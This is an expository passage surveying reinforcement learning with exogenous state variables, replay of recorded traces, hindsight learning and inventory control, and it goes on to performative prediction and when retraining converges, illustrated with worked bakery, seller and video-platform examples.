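In the April 2026 talk *Reinforcement Learning with Exogenous States and Rewards*, Dietterich (2026) still presented the decomposition as the main result. Dietterich and George Trimponias have since developed the other half of the project, algorithms that search for the exogenous part of the state while the agent is learning. The experiments in the talk all use synthetic problems and again show substantial speedups.

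### Should the agent forecast exogenous variables or ignore them?

The 2018 paper's supplement has a version of the drive to work in which a car crosses a small road network. Removing the effect of traffic from the reward made learning much faster. But in this network, traffic changes the reward by the same amount whichever road the car takes. Real traffic jams block some roads and leave others clear, so a driver who ignored the traffic would get stuck in them.

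In *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?*, Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) make this kind of complaint about earlier work by Dietterich and colleagues and by Efroni and colleagues, which filters out the exogenous process. They say this simplifies the algorithms but gives worse policies, because the ignored variables may contain useful information.

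The 2018 theorem removes a reward but keeps the variable, so the complaint doesn't apply to it. V_end and the transition probabilities of e still depend on z. In the experiments, too, all learners saw the whole state and differed only in the reward they trained on. In the same way, the bakery owner can remove the insurance from the accounts and still check the nearby hotel's price every morning to see whether there is a festival in town. The misreading is understandable because the paper's title includes the words "Removing Exogenous State Variables".

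Efroni and colleagues (2022), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Exogenous Information*, really do discard variables. But their assumptions make this harmless. They assume that the discarded variables do not affect the reward, and their transition probabilities factor more strictly than in the 2018 paper:

P(e′, z′ | e, z, a) = P(z′ | z) · P(e′ | e, a)

Here the second factor no longer contains z, so the discarded variables do not influence the part of the state that the agent keeps. Under this assumption, a dam operator would have to keep the inflow in e because it changes the water level, even though no operator can influence it. The variables that Efroni and colleagues discard are more like the colour of the boats on the reservoir, which can be ignored without making any policy worse.

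Liang and colleagues are wrong about what the two papers prove, but they are right that discarding every exogenous variable would be a bad general rule. In the earlier example, an owner who ignored the hotel's price would earn 5 a day instead of 6.

#### Keeping a few

Most exogenous variables don't matter for any given task, and an agent that tried to reason about all of them would never finish planning. Chitnis and Lozano-Pérez (2019), in *Learning Compact Models for Planning with Exogenous Processes*, give the example of a household robot. It can forget about the weather when it does the laundry but not when it mows the lawn. They call the set of exogenous variables that the agent keeps a "mask", and look for the mask with the highest score:

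score = expected utility in the real environment − λ × number of variables kept

The agent plans using only the variables it keeps, but the score measures how well the plan does in the full environment. The penalty for keeping one more variable is λ.

They prove that ignoring a set of variables costs nothing if three conditions hold:

1. The ignored variables do not affect the reward.
2. They do not affect how the endogenous state changes.
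3. They evolve independently of the exogenous variables that the agent keeps.

Efroni and colleagues' assumptions guarantee all three conditions. The third is the easiest to overlook. The hotel's price meets the first two, because it isn't part of the bakery's profit and doesn't affect its bread. But it moves with demand, because festivals raise both, so ignoring it costs the owner money.

Their algorithm follows the conditions in order. It first varies each exogenous variable while holding the rest fixed, and keeps those that change the reward. Then it adds variables one at a time, each time choosing the one that most improves its predictions of the part of the state it already keeps. It stops when the score no longer rises or no remaining variable would improve prediction. In the bakery, the first step would keep demand and the second would add the hotel's price.

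Exogeneity makes the second step much easier. The agent can simulate two exogenous variables to find out whether they move together, without having to choose any actions. If the variables were endogenous, they might seem related or unrelated only because of the policy the agent followed when it collected the data.

Chitnis and Lozano-Pérez tested the algorithm on simulated robots in busy environments. In one, a robot in a factory received a stream of tasks, and there were 22 exogenous variables. In the other, a robot had to find its way to objects through a crowd, with 124 exogenous variables and about 10⁸⁰ possible states. The average returns were:

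| Variables kept | Factory | Crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Found by adding variables at random while the score rises | 0 | 188 |
| Those that affect the reward | 186 | 260 |
| Those, plus variables that help to predict the state | 226 | 545 |

(In the crowd, the random method started from a better mask that the researchers had chosen by hand.) The last row of the table shows how much the third condition can matter. In the crowd, variables that helped only with prediction more than doubled the return. For example, if another robot might move the target object, tracking that robot helps the agent predict where the object will be. In one run, the algorithm stopped at 54 variables because a 55th would have raised the return by less than the penalty for keeping it.

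In these simulations, the agent knows from the start which variables are exogenous, and the other robots in the crowd follow fixed policies. Real robots and people would react to a robot in their way. Chitnis and Lozano-Pérez admit in a footnote that other agents typically react, but they still think it is well worth assuming otherwise in such complicated environments. They compare this to the way drivers treat traffic as given, although each driver slightly affects it. The assumption may be reasonable for traffic, but it seems less safe in a narrow corridor. People often step aside for a robot, and a robot that doesn't expect this might wait for a gap when it could go ahead. Chitnis and Lozano-Pérez also mention a more interesting option, in which the agent makes the assumption true by committing never to influence certain variables.

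#### Forecasting everything

Liang and colleagues want the agent to keep the whole exogenous process and learn to predict it. In their version of the Exo-MDP, the agent already knows the reward function and the rule that gives the next endogenous state:

e′ = f(e, a, z′)

This setting fits a shop that knows its own prices and how its stock changes. Tomorrow's stock is today's stock plus the order minus sales, and only demand is uncertain. One method, called Predict-Then-Optimize, estimates P(z′ | z) by counting how often each exogenous state z was followed by each state z′. It then solves the Bellman equation as if the estimates were exact. The agent never has to experiment, since it sees the same demand whatever it orders. The next section explains why this method works so well.

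They prove a bound on the method's regret, which is the utility it loses while learning by comparison with the best policy. Over K episodes of H steps each, the total regret is with high probability at most on the order of

H² · |Z| · √K

up to logarithmic factors, where |Z| is the number of exogenous states. The average loss per episode therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, so it takes four times as many episodes to halve the bound. The number of endogenous states and actions does not appear at all. A shop with a million possible stock levels has the same guarantee as one with ten.

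The guarantee does depend on the number of exogenous states, however, which limits the approach. Even if each of the 124 exogenous variables in the crowd could take only two values, there would be about 2 × 10³⁷ combinations. A robot could not count how often each one follows another, and the guarantee would be useless. Forecasting every exogenous variable makes sense for a shop with a few levels of demand, but the robot in the crowd has to choose which ones to forecast, the problem masks are meant to solve.

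Predict-Then-Optimize needs a rule for computing the next state. Q-learning, which Dietterich and colleagues used, doesn't, so it can run on a phone network whose behaviour nobody can write down. An agent could combine the ideas by removing a reward it can't influence, choosing a mask and forecasting the variables in that mask.

#### What the label leaves open

Wan and colleagues (2024) prove in *Exploiting Exogenous Structure for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* that any discrete MDP can be written as an Exo-MDP. The structural equations of the responsive bakery illustrate how. They contain a random draw between 0 and 1 that nothing influences. If we make that draw the exogenous variable, demand becomes endogenous, because it depends on the draw and on whether the bakery served everyone yesterday. The responsive bakery is then an Exo-MDP, and an owner who knows the 0.8 and the 0.4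 will find the right policy with it.

An owner who treats demand itself as the exogenous variable also has an Exo-MDP, so the theorem still applies. But this model leaves out the possibility that a small order can reduce later sales.

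## Learning from data that actions do not shape

If demand is exogenous, a bakery can use its old records to work out what any ordering policy would have earned, including policies it has never tried. Suppose demand at the fixed bakery was high on eight of the last ten days. Ordering 3 every day would have earned 8 × 9 − 2 × 11 = 50, and ordering 1 would have earned 10 × 3 = 30. It doesn't matter what the owner ordered on those days, because the same customers would have come anyway.

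An exogenous trace is the recorded sequence of the exogenous variables' values, here ten days of demand. We replay it by calculating what would have happened if we had used a new policy with the same values. Besides exogeneity, this requires the agent to know how its own part of the state changes and how its actions earn rewards, as the owner does from the price and cost of a loaf. The trace must also be complete, so it matters that the bakery counts the customers it turns away.

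Most data don't show how a different action would have turned out. If every patient in a hospital's records received drug A, nobody can calculate from those records how the same patients would have done on drug B. *Hindsight Learning for MDPs with Exogenous Inputs* (Sinclair, Frujeri and colleagues, 2023) points out that a learner with exogenous traces can calculate how any policy would have done on them. It proves that a policy's value is the average of its values on individual traces, so replaying the policy on many traces gives a good estimate.

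With few traces, a policy can still look good by luck. Suppose the two quiet days were the third and the seventh. The policy "order 1 on the third and seventh days, and 3 on all others" would have earned 78 on this record, but over the next ten days it would earn 46 on average, less than ordering 3 every day. The usual remedy in machine learning is to choose a policy using some of the data and test it on the rest, which also works for exogenous traces.

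### Planning with hindsight

Once a trace is complete, it is often fairly easy to calculate which actions would have been best. Sinclair and colleagues use such calculations to train a policy that has to act without knowing the future. Their example is a sailor who must choose a route before knowing the wind. The trip takes:

| Wind | Chance | Route 1 | Route 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| East | 49% | 100 | 1 |
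| West | 51% | 50 | 51 |
| Average | | 74.5 | 26.5 |

Route 2 is much faster on average, but route 1 is faster on 51% of days, if only by 1. A learner that copied whichever action was most often best in hindsight would choose the wrong route.

Sinclair and colleagues therefore score actions instead of copying them:

score of a in state s = average over traces of [reward now + most the agent could earn afterwards if it knew the rest of the trace]

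The agent takes the action with the highest score. In the sailing example, the agent makes only one choice, so a route's score is the negative of its average duration, and route 2 scores highest.

A sailor who learned by trial and error would have to sail both routes many times. With replay, the sailor can use each day's wind to work out how long both routes would have taken, and can keep taking whichever looks faster. Sinclair and colleagues add that comparing the routes on the same days is more precise, because their durations usually rise and fall together. In their table, however, the durations move in opposite directions, so comparing both routes on the same hundred days is only as precise as sailing each on fifty days. The benefit of replay here is that the sailor doesn't have to spend fifty days on the slow route.

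The scores are too optimistic, since no real agent will know the rest of the trace. In the fixed bakery, an owner who knew each day's demand in advance would order 3 on busy days and 1 on quiet ones, and earn 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 3 = 7.8 a day. A real owner can earn only 5. This optimism does no harm as long as the owner is only choosing today's order, because it raises both orders' scores equally.

But suppose someone offers the owner 6 to rent the oven for tomorrow. The owner should accept, because baking would earn only 5 on average. An owner who relied on the hindsight calculation would refuse, because it puts the value of a day of baking at 7.8. If such an offer came every day, that owner would earn an average of 1 a day less than by accepting, indefinitely.

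Sinclair and colleagues call the difference between the two overestimates the "hindsight bias". Here it is 2.8, because the calculation overestimates refusing by 2.8 and does not overestimate accepting. They prove that the regret of their scoring rule is at most the sum of these biases over the states the agent visits, and that in some Exo-MDPs the regret grows in proportion to the number of steps, as it does with the oven. Hindsight learning is therefore safe only where the bias is small. They show that it is small in several problems of allocating limited resources.

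One of their tests used a hiring problem in which candidates arrive one at a time and the employer must accept or reject each on the spot. The employer can hire three-fifths of them. Each learner had just one recorded sequence of candidates to learn from. The table gives the shortfall from the best possible policy:

| | 5 candidates | 10 candidates | 100 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight learning | 2.4% | 2.1% | 2.6% |
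| Q-learning | 24.8% | 25.1% | 3.7% |
| Accept everyone until the places are full | 24.8% | 25.1% | 22.4% |

Q-learning did no better than the crude rule until the sequence was long.

They also tested the method on a cloud computing problem, in which an operator tries to run customers' virtual machines on as few physical computers as possible. In a simulation with 80 computers and recorded requests from Microsoft's Azure cloud, two versions of hindsight learning used on average 4.3 and 3.7 fewer computers than a standard packing rule. Perfect foresight would have reduced the number by about 5. Three standard reinforcement learning methods did slightly worse than the packing rule.

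In a more realistic simulation of five large clusters, the savings over the packing rule were only 0.1% to 0.7%, and were statistically significant in three of the clusters. Because the requests were real but the assignments were simulated, the results depend on the assumption that customers would have sent the same requests wherever the operator had placed their machines.

### Learning without exploration

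A learning agent usually has to explore by trying actions that look second-best in case they turn out to be better. Liang and colleagues prove that this is unnecessary in an Exo-MDP if the agent knows the reward function and how the endogenous state changes. The agent can take whichever action looks best on the data so far, which they call "pure exploitation".

The simplest case is an agent that makes a single choice per round and can calculate afterwards what every option would have earned. It picks the option with the highest average so far. After k rounds, its expected loss in the next one is at most

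σ · √(2 · log A / k)

where A is the number of options and σ measures how much the rewards vary. More options hardly matter. Going from 10 to 1,000 raises the bound by a factor of only 1.7, because each round is informative about all of them.

When choices have later effects, the agent can use Predict-Then-Optimize, the method from the previous section. Its regret over K episodes is at most on the order of H² · |Z| · √K.

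This is hard to prove because regret compares the agent's policy with the best policy, which the agent may never have followed. Most proofs deal with this by using an optimistic agent. Unlike a greedy agent, it adds a bonus to the value of uncertain actions, so that its estimate is at least as high as the true value of the best policy.

Liang and colleagues instead imagine the best policy running alongside the agent on the same exogenous trace. A shop that followed the best policy might have had different stock on day 5, but it would have faced the same demand. The error in estimating the best policy's value therefore depends only on how often each level of demand has occurred, which the agent has observed.

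This is also why the amount of data needed does not depend on the size of the endogenous state. Suppose the operator of the reservoir with ten levels, ten inflows and five releases has 1,000 days of data. A learner that treats the whole state as one block has to estimate what follows each of 500 combinations of level, inflow and release, with an average of two observations of each. An operator who knows that the next level is the current level plus inflow minus release only has to estimate what follows each of the ten inflows, with an average of 100 observations of each. If the level were measured ten times more finely, the first learner would have 0.2 observations per combination, while the operator would still have 100 per inflow.

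Liang and colleagues' second method handles endogenous states that vary continuously, such as a battery's charge. It approximates the value function by a weighted sum of d chosen features, and its regret depends on d instead of the number of states. If the features can't represent the true values, the regret bound has an extra term that grows in proportion to K.

In simulations of both methods, the greedy agents had lower regret than versions with optimism bonuses. The discrete problems were tiny, with five endogenous states, five exogenous states and three actions, but the result makes sense because an exploration bonus can lead the agent away from the action it estimates to be best, and in an Exo-MDP with known dynamics this brings no extra information.

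### When greedy learning fails

Liang and colleagues also prove that pure exploitation can fail if the agent doesn't know either the reward function or how the endogenous state changes. For every such method, there is a problem on which its regret grows in proportion to K.

For example, a gambler might have two slot machines, one that pays 1 with probability 0.6 and another that pays 1 with probability 0.5. The gambler tries each once and from then on always plays the one with the higher average. With probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, the better machine pays nothing on its first try and the worse one pays. The better machine's average is then 0 and the worse machine's average will always be above 0, so the gambler never goes back to the better one. The expected loss is therefore at least 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 per play, for as long as the gambler plays.

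The gambler's actions don't change the machines, so the machines are exogenous. But the gambler can't calculate what the other machine would have paid, and so can't replay past rounds with a different choice. Unknown dynamics cause the same problem, because an agent that doesn't know where an untried action would have led can't calculate what it would have earned.

Liang and colleagues conclude that the structure of an Exo-MDP is necessary for pure exploitation, but this is true only as a worst-case claim. Their review of earlier work lists other settings in which greedy learners do well, for example when the situations learners face vary enough to make them try different actions.

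### Tighter bounds

Maran and colleagues reduce the dependence on the number of exogenous states from |Z| to its square root. Their method ExAVI (Exogenous-Aware Value Iteration) is so close to Predict-Then-Optimize that the improvement seems to come mainly from the proof. With |E| for the number of endogenous states and |A| for the number of actions, the leading terms are:

| | Regret, up to constants and logarithms |
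|---|---|
| UCBVI, a standard method for any MDP | H² · √(\|E\| · \|Z\| · \|A\| · K) |
| Predict-Then-Optimize | H² · \|Z\| · √K |
| ExAVI | H² · √(\|Z\| · K) |
| Lower bound for any method | √(\|Z\| · K) |

The upper and lower bounds match in |Z| and K, so no method can improve on ExAVI's dependence on either. The best possible dependence on the episode length H is still unknown, because the bounds differ in H.

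The lower bound comes from a guessing game. In each episode, the environment picks one of N coins at random, and the agent bets on heads or tails. Every coin is slightly biased, but the agent doesn't know which way. Over K episodes, each coin is picked about K/N times. If its bias is around 1/√(K/N), the agent can't reliably tell the direction of the bias from that many tosses, so it loses on the order of √(K/N) on that coin. Over all N coins, this adds up to √(N · K). The agent can't learn faster by betting differently, because its bets don't affect which coin is picked.

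### A taxi in traffic and a seller of shares

Maran and colleagues tested ExAVI on a simulated taxi that picks up and delivers passengers on a grid of 25 squares. The taxi earns 20 for each delivery, loses 10 for an invalid pickup or drop-off, and loses 1 for any other step. Traffic blocks each of three central squares with probability 0.3 at every step, whatever the taxi does. The taxi sees which squares are blocked and has 200 steps to make as many deliveries as possible.

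ExAVI reached the best policy within the first few episodes, while UCBVI needed thousands to do about as well. Part of this gap arose because ExAVI was given the endogenous dynamics, which describe how the taxi moves, while UCBVI had to learn them. The experiment therefore measures the combined benefit of having these dynamics from the start and treating traffic as exogenous.

The theorem also doesn't explain why ExAVI learned so quickly. Even ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound for 200 steps and eight traffic patterns is higher than the largest possible loss until the agent has driven at least 320,000 episodes, and the experiment had only 5,000.

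The second experiment had an agent sell 100 shares over 200 steps. The price moved randomly among 1,000 values between 90 and 110, on the assumption that the agent's sales did not affect it. The reward was revenue minus trading costs and a penalty for the risk of holding shares.

UCBVI and ExAVI would have needed too much computation here, so Maran and colleagues used ExAQ, a version of Q-learning. Ordinary Q-learning updates one estimate per step, for the action the agent took in the state it was in. ExAQ uses each observed price change to calculate what would have happened for every possible number of shares and every possible sale. With 101 values of each, it updates 10,201 estimates at once. Each step takes more computation, but the agent needs far fewer steps.

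ExAQ got close to its final performance within 10 to 100 episodes, while ordinary Q-learning improved slowly throughout. PPO, a widely used method based on neural networks, reached a similar return but was unstable during training. Q-learning and PPO sold nearly everything in the first 25 steps. ExAQ sold more gradually and finished around step 90, which is closer to the selling pattern recommended in financial theory for this kind of problem.

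### Ordering stock at Amazon

The largest reported tests of replay have been in inventory control. In *Deep Inventory Management*, Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues (2022) used Amazon's historical data to train a policy that orders stock for the company. They treated demand, delivery times, purchase costs and selling prices as exogenous. They included selling prices, even though a retailer sets its own, because they argue that a retailer that matches its competitors' prices has little choice about what to charge.

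They had to repair the traces first, because a shop that runs out of a product records its sales and not the demand. An online shop can still count views of the product's page. If 100 views normally lead to 5 sales, then 200 views while the product is out of stock suggest a demand of about 10. With demand filled in, they could replay the traces under any ordering policy. Because they knew the equations for stock and profit, they could also calculate how a small change to the policy would have changed the profit on each trace, and adjust the policy accordingly. *Learning Advantage Function Surrogates via Convex Conjugate Matching* (Maggiar, 2026) still uses this approach to train ordering policies at Amazon.

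In a real trial with about 10,000 products over 26 weeks, Madeka and colleagues' policy held about 12% less stock without a significant loss of revenue. *Learning an Inventory Control Policy with General Inventory Arrival Dynamics* (2023) describes three later trials at a large online retailer, each comparing a learned policy with the existing one for several months. The reward rose by 3.5% and 2.7% in two of them and did not clearly change in the other. These trials are good evidence that policies trained by replay can work in practice, but weaker evidence that demand is exogenous, because a policy might beat its predecessor even if customers responded to it.

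*Forecasting from Counterfactual Simulator Rollouts* (Wang, Perrault-Joncas and colleagues, 2026) checks a replay simulator against two real deployments of ordering policies, one covering about 20,000 products for a year and the other about 100,000 products for three months. The simulator started each week from the real state and used the demand and delivery times that then occurred. Its estimate of the total volume of goods arriving was off by an average of 13.2% in the first deployment and 11.8% in the second.

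For individual products, simulated sales matched real ones almost perfectly, but real orders were about 0.7 times as large as simulated ones. The match on sales does not show whether customers responded to the new policy, because the simulator received as input the demand recorded under that policy. Any response would already have been in that data, and the simulated sales would have matched just as well.

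In a harder test, Wang and colleagues forecast arrivals before seeing what happened. They trained one model on simulated runs of the new policy and another on real data from earlier policies. Although the simulator was noticeably inaccurate, the model trained on simulations had a lower error in both deployments, by 1.2 to 3.1 percentage points in the first and 12.5 to 18.7 in the second.

### Replaying demand that did respond

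*InvEvolve* (2026), a study of ordering rules written by language models, defines "replay-to-deployment mismatch" as the difference between the conditions in which a policy is tested by replay and those in which it is used. In the responsive bakery, this mismatch is large enough to reverse the conclusion.

Suppose the owner has always ordered 1, so someone goes home without bread whenever demand is high. If the chance of high demand is 0.8 after a day when everyone was served and 0.4 after any other day, then in the long run demand is high on 4 out of 7 days in the records.

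The owner now replays these records to estimate what ordering 3 a day would have earned. For a typical week, the estimate is 4 × 9 − 3 × 11 = 3, or 0.43 a day. Ordering 1 earns 3 a day, so the owner concludes that the larger order would be a bad mistake. In fact, ordering 3 every day would keep the customers coming and earn 5 a day on average.

More data would not correct this. As the owner keeps ordering 1, the share of busy days approaches 4 in 7 and the estimate settles on the wrong value. If the owner had always ordered 3 instead, replay would have correctly given 5 a day for ordering 3 and 3 a day for ordering 1, which earns the same whatever demand is.

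## Modelling an environment that responds to decisions

The responsive bakery's records describe demand only under the policy that produced them. To compare policies, the owner has to treat the distribution of demand as a function of the order. Machine-learning researchers write D(θ) for the distribution of data that follows from a decision θ.

The decision is often itself a forecast. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives the example of a video platform that expects a visitor to like a video and therefore displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. A traffic service that forecasts an empty road makes its own forecast wrong, because drivers switch to that road and fill it. Lucas's critique concerned the same problem in economic policy.

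### Can a public forecast come true?

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that nobody could forecast the economy with theory and statistics alone, because any forecast with enough authority would change what people did and so invalidate itself. Grunberg and Modigliani disagreed in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), as did Herbert Simon in a paper published the same year. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private forecasts, which don't influence events, from public ones, which people can react to, and asked when a public forecast could still come true. They studied prices, while Simon studied elections, where a forecast may lead voters to support the likely winner or the underdog.

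Let ŷ be the published forecast and R(ŷ) the outcome that follows. Suppose a candidate would get 60% of the vote if nobody published a forecast. A forecast above 50% makes some supporters stay at home, and the candidate loses a quarter of a point for every point above 50%. If a forecaster publishes 60%, the forecast will be wrong, because the candidate gets R(60%) = 57.5%. But if the forecaster publishes 58%, the candidate loses two points and gets R(58%) = 58%, as forecast.

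A correct public forecast always exists if R is continuous, which means that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. The vote share lies between 0 and 1, so the outcome can't be below a forecast of 0 or above a forecast of 1. As the forecast ŷ goes from 0 to 1, the difference R(ŷ) − ŷ therefore starts at zero or higher and ends at zero or lower. Because R is continuous, the difference must be zero for some forecast in that range, and that forecast equals the outcome. This forecast is called a fixed point of R. For forecasts of several quantities at once, the same conclusion follows from Brouwer's fixed-point theorem.

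Grunberg and Modigliani seem too optimistic in concluding that the main difficulty in social forecasting is to get the private forecast right. The forecaster also has to know R, including how far people will believe the forecast, as Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*. If only half as many voters react in the election example, the correct forecast is 58.9% instead of 58%. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a model of markets under uncertainty, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy.

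Continuity also fails whenever people act on a threshold. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) discusses hospitals that forecast which patients will soon be readmitted and offer extra care to those at high risk. Suppose, for illustration, that a patient's risk is 30% without extra care and 10% with it, and that the hospital offers the care if the forecast is above 20%. Any forecast above 20% then leads to a risk of 10%, and any other forecast leads to a risk of 30%, so no forecast for this patient can be accurate.

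Their other example is a forecast of whether a patient will die. Suppose the risk of death is 40% with intensive treatment and 95% without it, and doctors withdraw treatment if the forecast is above 90%. Forecasts of 40% and 95% would then both come true. Palacio-Vera describes a more extreme case, in which everyone does what they expect others to do, as in a bank run. If everyone believes the public forecast, it can come true even if no correct private forecast was possible.

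Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that accurate forecasting is always possible, however people respond. This is consistent with the example of the returning patients because the forecasts only have to be right on average. If the hospital forecasts slightly more than 20% for half of such patients and slightly less for the other half, half of them get extra care and 20% of the whole group come back. Perdomo also shows that accurate forecasts are often undesirable, and the 95% forecast is an obvious case.

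### Stable and optimal decisions

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) generalised the question from a single published number to any predictive model with adjustable parameters θ. In the notation of causal models, D(θ) is the distribution of the data z under do(θ). They assume that the same θ always produces the same distribution, whatever came before. The responsive bakery fits this assumption only after the owner has kept to the same order for some time.

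Let ℓ(z; θ) be the loss from using θ when the data turn out to be z. (For an agent that maximises utility, the loss is minus the utility.) There are then two ways for a decision to be the best one:

- θ* is performatively stable if θ = θ* minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) when z comes from D(θ*).
- θ* is performatively optimal if θ = θ* minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) when z comes from D(θ).

The test for stability holds the data fixed while it compares decisions. The test for optimality lets each decision produce its own data.

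Suppose a seller chooses an effort θ, which costs θ²/2, and earns θz, where z is what customers pay per unit of effort. Customers pay more for better service, so z averages 1 + 0.25θ. The seller doesn't know this, and each season picks the best effort for last season's average z. For a given z, profit is θz − θ²/2, which is highest at θ = z.

| Effort | Average z | Profit | Effort that looks best for this z |
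|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| 1.25 | 1.3125 | 0.86 | 1.3125 |
| 4/3 | 4/3 | 0.89 | 4/3 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

Starting from an effort of 0, the seller moves to 1, then 1.25, then 1.3125, and converges to 4/3, the only stable effort. But if we include the environment's response in the profit formula, profit at effort θ is θ(1 + 0.25θ) − θ²/2 = θ − 0.25θ², which is highest at θ = 2.

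The gap arises because retraining treats z as given. A small increase in effort θ brings in z per unit of added effort, and it also raises z, which adds another 0.25θ per unit. The seller counts only the first benefit and stops at θ = 4/3, where that benefit equals the marginal cost of effort. At that point, more effort would still bring a net gain of 1/3 per unit.

The optimal effort of 2 isn't stable. A seller who started there would see an average z of 1.5 and calculate that reducing effort to 1.5 would raise profit from 1 to 1.125, but profit would actually fall to 0.94. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers because the data from a stable decision give the agent no reason to doubt it.

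There can also be more than one stable point. In the responsive bakery, both orders are stable, because an owner who always places the same order gets records in which that order looks best.

### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if ε < γ/β, where the three numbers mean the following:

- Sensitivity ε measures the response. If θ changes by 1, the distribution of the data shifts by at most ε. (They use the "earth mover's distance", the smallest average distance by which we would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other.)
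- Strong convexity γ measures how sharply the loss curves as θ changes. If γ is large, the loss has a narrow valley, and it takes a large change in the data to move the bottom of the valley far.
- Smoothness β limits how much the slope of the loss can change when the data, or θ, change by 1.

To see why the condition works, we can change θ by 1. The data shift by at most ε, so the slope of the average loss changes by at most εβ. The best decision is where the slope is zero. Because the slope changes by at least γ for each unit of θ, the best decision moves by at most εβ/γ. If this ratio is below 1, any two sellers who start from different efforts get closer with each round of retraining and end up at the same effort.

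For the seller, the loss is θ²/2 − θz and its slope is θ − z, so β and γ are both 1. With ε at 0.25, the effort's distance from 4/3 should shrink by a factor of four each time, which matches the computed distances of 4/3, 1/3, 1/12 and 1/48. If z averaged 1 + 1.2θ instead, the efforts would grow without limit, as 1, 2.2, 3.64 and so on.

Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail if any of the conditions is missing. Without curvature, even a tiny response to the decision can make it fail. If the loss is linear in θ, the best decision is at one end of the allowed range, and a slight change in the data can move it to the other end. In their example, retraining alternates between −1 and 1 forever.

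Stable decisions are close to optimal ones when the environment responds weakly to decisions. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the distance between them is at most 2Lε/γ, where L is the most the loss can change when z changes by 1. If the seller's effort can't exceed 2, L is 2 and the distance is at most 1. The actual distance is 2/3.

When responses are stronger, retraining can converge to a bad decision. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic prove in *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) that the only stable point can be the worst possible decision, even where retraining reliably converges to it. Suppose customers pay nothing to a seller who makes no effort, and z averages 0.75θ. Profit is then 0.75θ² − θ²/2 = θ²/4, so more effort always raises profit. A seller who starts at an effort of 4 earns 4, sees an average z of 3, and reduces effort to 3. Profit falls to 2.25, z falls too, and the seller cuts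 effort again. Because the sensitivity of 0.75 meets the condition for convergence, effort and profit both converge to zero.

### Strong responses

Two papers from 2026 ask what retraining does when the response is too strong for this theorem. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, study algorithms that update their model after each new observation and have low regret. Regret here means the algorithm's total loss minus that of the best single model on the same data. (In earlier sections it meant the loss compared with the best policy, including that policy's effects on the data.)

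They prove that all such algorithms reach performative stability however the environment responds, but in a weaker sense than before. A mixture that picks one of the algorithm's T past models at random for each new case is stable up to an error of regret/T, which shrinks towards zero as T grows. The proof compares this mixture with any fixed model on the data that the mixture produces. Random differences between expected and actual losses average out, and by the definition of regret, the fixed model's average advantage on the recorded data is at most regret/T.

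One of their examples has no single stable model. The outcome is 1 if the forecast is 1/2 or less, and 0 if it is higher. A forecaster who always repeats the last outcome alternates between 0 and 1. If the forecaster instead starts at 0 and then uses the average of all outcomes so far, the forecasts are 0, 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5 and so on. They approach 1/2 while the outcomes keep alternating. On these outcomes, no constant forecast does better than 1/2 in the long run, so the mixture is stable. But a forecaster who always said 1/2 would see only 1s.

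The mixture in this example also happens to be close to optimal, but in general it need not be. Low regret means that no rival would have done much better on the data that the algorithm's own models produced, but a rival might have produced better data. A seller who sets effort to the average z of all past seasons therefore still ends up at 4/3.

Farina and Perdomo use mixtures to avoid the difficulty of finding a single stable model. They cite another recent result that, once the response is strong enough, finding one can be as hard as any problem in PPAD, a class of problems for which nobody knows an efficient general method.

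Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, looks at what retraining selects for. In the main example, a platform predicts how long visitors will watch each video and promotes the videos with high predictions. The time they actually spend is

watch time = α × quality + β × prediction

Quality is what Hardt calls the stable signal, because it doesn't depend on the model. If β is 1 or more, plain retraining doesn't settle, because high predictions keep producing even higher ones. Hardt adds a penalty δ on large predictions, which is a common technique in machine learning known as regularisation. Each round of retraining then gives

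new prediction = (α × quality + β × old prediction) / (1 + δ)

This converges if β lies between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ, so a large enough penalty can tame any feedback. For example, let α be 1, β be 2 and δ be 4, and suppose the platform starts with the wrong favourite:

| Round | Prediction for video A (quality 3) | Prediction for video B (quality 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 1.08 |
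| 3 | 0.94 | 0.63 |
| Limit | 1 | 0.33 |

After three rounds the better video is ahead, and in the limit the predictions have the same ratio as the qualities, 3 to 1. But the predictions are much too low. Visitors end up watching video A for 3 + 2 × 1 = 5 units of time, while the platform predicts 1. Hardt acknowledges that retraining recovers the direction of the stable signal (here the ranking of the videos) but not its size.

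The ranking also depends on the feedback being equally strong for all videos. Suppose video B has a catchy title, so that its β is 4.5. Its prediction then converges to 1/(5 − 4.5) = 2, and it stays permanently ahead of the better video. Hardt's theorems still guarantee convergence in such cases, but they don't guarantee that the resulting predictions rank the videos by quality.

Hardt applies the same reasoning to language models that train partly on text from earlier models. If 90% of the training text comes from the previous model and 10% is fresh human text, the gap between the model and human text shrinks by 10% each round, and about 10% of it is left after 22 rounds. This calculation assumes unlimited data and perfect training.

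### Decisions that change the probabilities

Retraining captures the environment's response only through its effects on the data. A modeller can instead write the response into the model from the start, as in an MDP's transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a). Stochastic programming, a branch of operations research, traditionally uses a list of possible events, such as dry and wet years, whose probabilities don't depend on the planner's decisions. This keeps the calculations manageable even for problems with thousands of decision variables.

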